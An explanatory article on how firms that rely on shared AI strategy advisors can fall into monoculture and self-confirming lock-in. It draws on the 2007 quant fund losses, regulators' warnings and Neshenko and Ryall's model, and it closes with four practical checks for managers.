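Shared models can cause losses even when their forecasts are right. Quantitative funds use statistical models to choose which shares to buy and which to bet against. By 2007 many of them held similar positions and had borrowed heavily to enlarge small returns. From 7 to 9 August several large funds suffered sudden losses, although the American stock market ended the week slightly higher.

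Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo of MIT reconstructed the episode by simulating a simple strategy of this kind. It lost about 7% in three days, then recovered most of the loss on 10 August. With the borrowing they assumed, a fund would have lost roughly a quarter of its capital in those three days. They inferred that at least one large fund had sold its positions quickly, perhaps because it needed cash after losses elsewhere. Its trades moved prices against every fund with similar holdings, and some of those funds then sold to stay within their risk limits. This remains a hypothesis, since the researchers could not see the funds' trades.

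The quick recovery suggests that the models were no worse than before at estimating what the shares were worth. The funds had underestimated how many others held the same positions and might have to sell them. A fund that sold on the third day locked in its losses, while one that was able to wait a day got much of the money back.

A similar problem can arise without borrowing or share prices. Suppose a new city offers appliance makers a total of €12 million a year in profit before the cost of a local sales network, which is €5 million for each firm. A firm that enters alone earns €7 million. If two firms enter and share the market equally, each earns €1 million, and if three do, each loses €1 million. An advisor that tells each of three firms to enter can therefore give all three bad advice even if it is right about the size of the market and the costs.

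### Warnings from authorities

Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, warned in 2023 that AI could lead investors to make similar decisions because they all get the same signal from one model or data supplier. In April 2025 the Bank of England warned that AI-based trading could lead firms to take similar positions and sell together during market stress, and that a flaw in a widely used model could cause many lenders to misjudge the same risks. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reported that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI use and lacked good data on firms' dependence on a few suppliers.

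These were warnings, and evidence from real markets is only starting to appear. Ballestero and colleagues cite a 2026 field study by Cao and colleagues that found monoculture emerging in cryptocurrency trading as traders gained access to generative AI. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulated a freight market in which prices, capacity and ratings all responded to the choices of AI shippers. The shippers made extremely similar choices on the first day, but whether they kept doing so depended on the market's rules. Strategic decisions are corrected this way much more slowly, because a firm may have built its factory before it learns that three rivals are building one too.

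Competition authorities also worry that AI tools could help competitors coordinate. In 2026 Daniel Glad, a criminal antitrust official at the US Department of Justice, said companies should be asking "whether the tool facilitates coordination with competitors". Firms that follow similar advice might keep prices high without speaking to each other, and one recent model shows how.

### How a well-calibrated advisor gets stuck

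In *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, Neshenko and Ryall (2026) ask what happens when every firm in an industry delegates its strategy to its own AI agent. Each agent has a forecast for every business model in its catalogue, which may contain trillions. It chooses the one with the best forecast, observes the result and updates its beliefs, but it never observes what the other business models would have earned.

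They prove that the market settles into an approximate **self-confirming equilibrium**. Each agent makes the best choice according to its own forecasts, which closely match the results it observes. But its forecasts for options it has not tried can still be badly wrong. This causes lock-in, where firms stay with a course because they never try the alternatives and so never get evidence about them.

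Suppose the appliance maker can sell through shops or rent its machines to customers by subscription. Shops would earn €10 million a year and subscriptions €14 million, but nobody knows this. The advisor starts with forecasts of €9 million for shops and €8 million for subscriptions, so the firm chooses shops. If the advisor gives its first forecast the same weight as one year of results, its forecast for shops rises to €9.5 million after one year and €9.9 million after nine. Its forecast for subscriptions stays at €8 million because the firm has no results from them. The firm earns €4 million a year less than it could, while the advisor appears almost perfectly calibrated in the firm's records.

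If the advisor had instead overestimated subscriptions, the firm would have tried them, seen the disappointing results and gone back to shops. Lock-in is therefore much more likely to preserve undue pessimism about untried options than undue optimism.

A competitor might try subscriptions and show that they work, but it is less likely to try them if it uses the same advisor. Hedden and Raghavan simulated people repeatedly choosing between two options, always taking the one with the better record so far. When everyone shared one record, they failed to identify the better option more often than when separate groups kept their own. With a shared record, an unlucky start could lead everyone to abandon the better option. If five separate groups each had an independent 20% chance of abandoning it, all five would do so only about 0.03% of the time. The advantage of separate records may be much smaller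 in practice, since even a few people who ignore the recommendations can produce enough evidence for the rest.

### Why managers may leave a profitable lock-in alone

In Neshenko and Ryall's own example, two firms choose how much to produce. If both produce 22.5 units, the price is 55 and each earns 1,013. If one raised its output to 30 while the other stayed at 22.5, it would earn 1,125. If both produced 30, the price would fall to 40 and each would earn 900. But both agents start out forecasting low profits from the larger output, so neither tries it, and each year's results confirm that the smaller output is profitable. The agents' ignorance keeps prices high without any agreement or threat, which benefits the firms at their customers' expense.

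A manager who suspects that a better business model exists must therefore consider what the search could disturb. Neshenko and Ryall's rule is to search only if

η δᵈ (2ω − 1) s / (1 − δ) > K + φ + η (1 − δᵈ) V

η is the chance of finding a better model, s is the yearly saving it would bring, and d is the number of years the market takes to settle again. δ is today's value of a euro received next year. ω is the chance that rivals stay passive, K is the cost of the search, φ is the expected cost of retaliation or disruption, and V is the value of carrying on as before.

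A firm has less reason to break the lock-in when it is more profitable. Suppose η is 0.5, s is €4 million, d is 1, δ is 0.9, ω is 0.8, K is €2 million and φ is €1 million. The left side is then €10.8 million. For a firm earning €10 million a year, V is €100 million and the right side is €8 million, so it should search. For a firm earning €20 million a year, V is €200 million and the right side is €13 million, so it should leave things as they are.

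Much of this caution comes from the last term, which counts all the firm's existing profit as lost while the market settles. A pilot in one city would put far less at risk. If only a tenth of the second firm's profit were exposed, the right side would fall to €4 million and the search would be worthwhile. But the rule may understate the danger of a price war, because it subtracts only the value of the saving when rivals respond aggressively, and a real price war could cost much more.

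### Whether only people can add new options

Neshenko and Ryall assume that an AI agent can combine everything in its catalogue, but only people can notice that the catalogue is incomplete and add to it. They say colleagues object to this assumption more than to any other, and leave open how long it will hold. Much of their support for it is research on the limits of AI from 2024 or earlier, which is a poor guide to current models.

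In a company, an AI advisor may be limited more by its permissions than by its ability. An advisor that can search the web and read customer complaints may propose a business model that nobody listed, but it can't add that model to the choices under consideration if the firm lets it score only approved options. Neshenko and Ryall note that people need no special mental power to help, since they may know about different things than the agent does.

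Their main result doesn't depend on this assumption. The agents stop trying new options long before they have exhausted the catalogue, so a firm could have a highly inventive advisor and still be locked in. The result does depend on the market's underlying rules staying the same, because a recession or a new technology would make the forecasts wrong and could start the search again. The problem isn't unique to AI, since managers who learn only from what they have tried can get stuck in the same way.

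### Four checks

The first check is to find out what advice a rival would get. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) points out that anyone who asks the same tool can often predict or reproduce a popular assistant's advice. Someone outside the project could describe the appliance maker using only public facts and ask several popular models, in 20 fresh conversations, which city it should enter. If 16 answers name the city the company's own advisor chose, the board should assume that competitors may have the same idea.

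Closing a factory that loses money may be right even if rivals get the same advice, but the profit from entering a city depends on whether they enter too. If the board thinks there is an 80% chance that both rivals will enter and a 20% chance that neither will, the company's expected profit is €0.6 million a year (0.2 × 7 − 0.8 × 1), not the €7 million it would make alone. It might choose the second-ranked city or wait to see who moves. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that firms can get much better results overall when they account for one another's use of a shared algorithm than when they simply follow it.

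The second check is whether the firm's private data change the advisor's ranking. In a hiring example from Ballestero and colleagues, two firms can screen candidates using CVs or reference letters, which are equally informative. If each firm uses a different source, 73% of the people hired are highly productive, compared with 69% if both use the same one. The appliance maker could give its advisor repair records, which show what customers in each city buy and break. As in the earlier test that changed the factory's wages, it can then compare the rankings with and without these records.

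The third is a budget for options the advisor ranks low, perhaps 5% of what the firm spends on new projects. It should fund small, reversible trials of options whose forecasts are especially uncertain. One established method ranks each option by the top of its plausible range. If shops should earn €10 million give or take €1 million, and subscriptions €8 million give or take €5 million, the firm would try subscriptions, because they could earn up to €13 million and shops only €11 million. Suppose a pilot costs €1 million and there is a 15% chance that subscriptions would earn €4 million a year more than shops. The expected gain over five years is €3 million, before the cost of a full launch. Choosing some of the trials by lot would stop managers from using the budget for their favourite projects.

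Finally, the firm needs a fixed date for reviewing the list of options itself. Neshenko and Ryall recommend management-led "frame audits", prompted by events such as persistent forecast errors or a market shock. But in a lock-in the forecasts are accurate, so a review triggered by errors may never happen. The appliance maker could hold a review every year, starting by counting the options it tried for the first time and those the advisor has ranked low for three years without any result to support the ranking.
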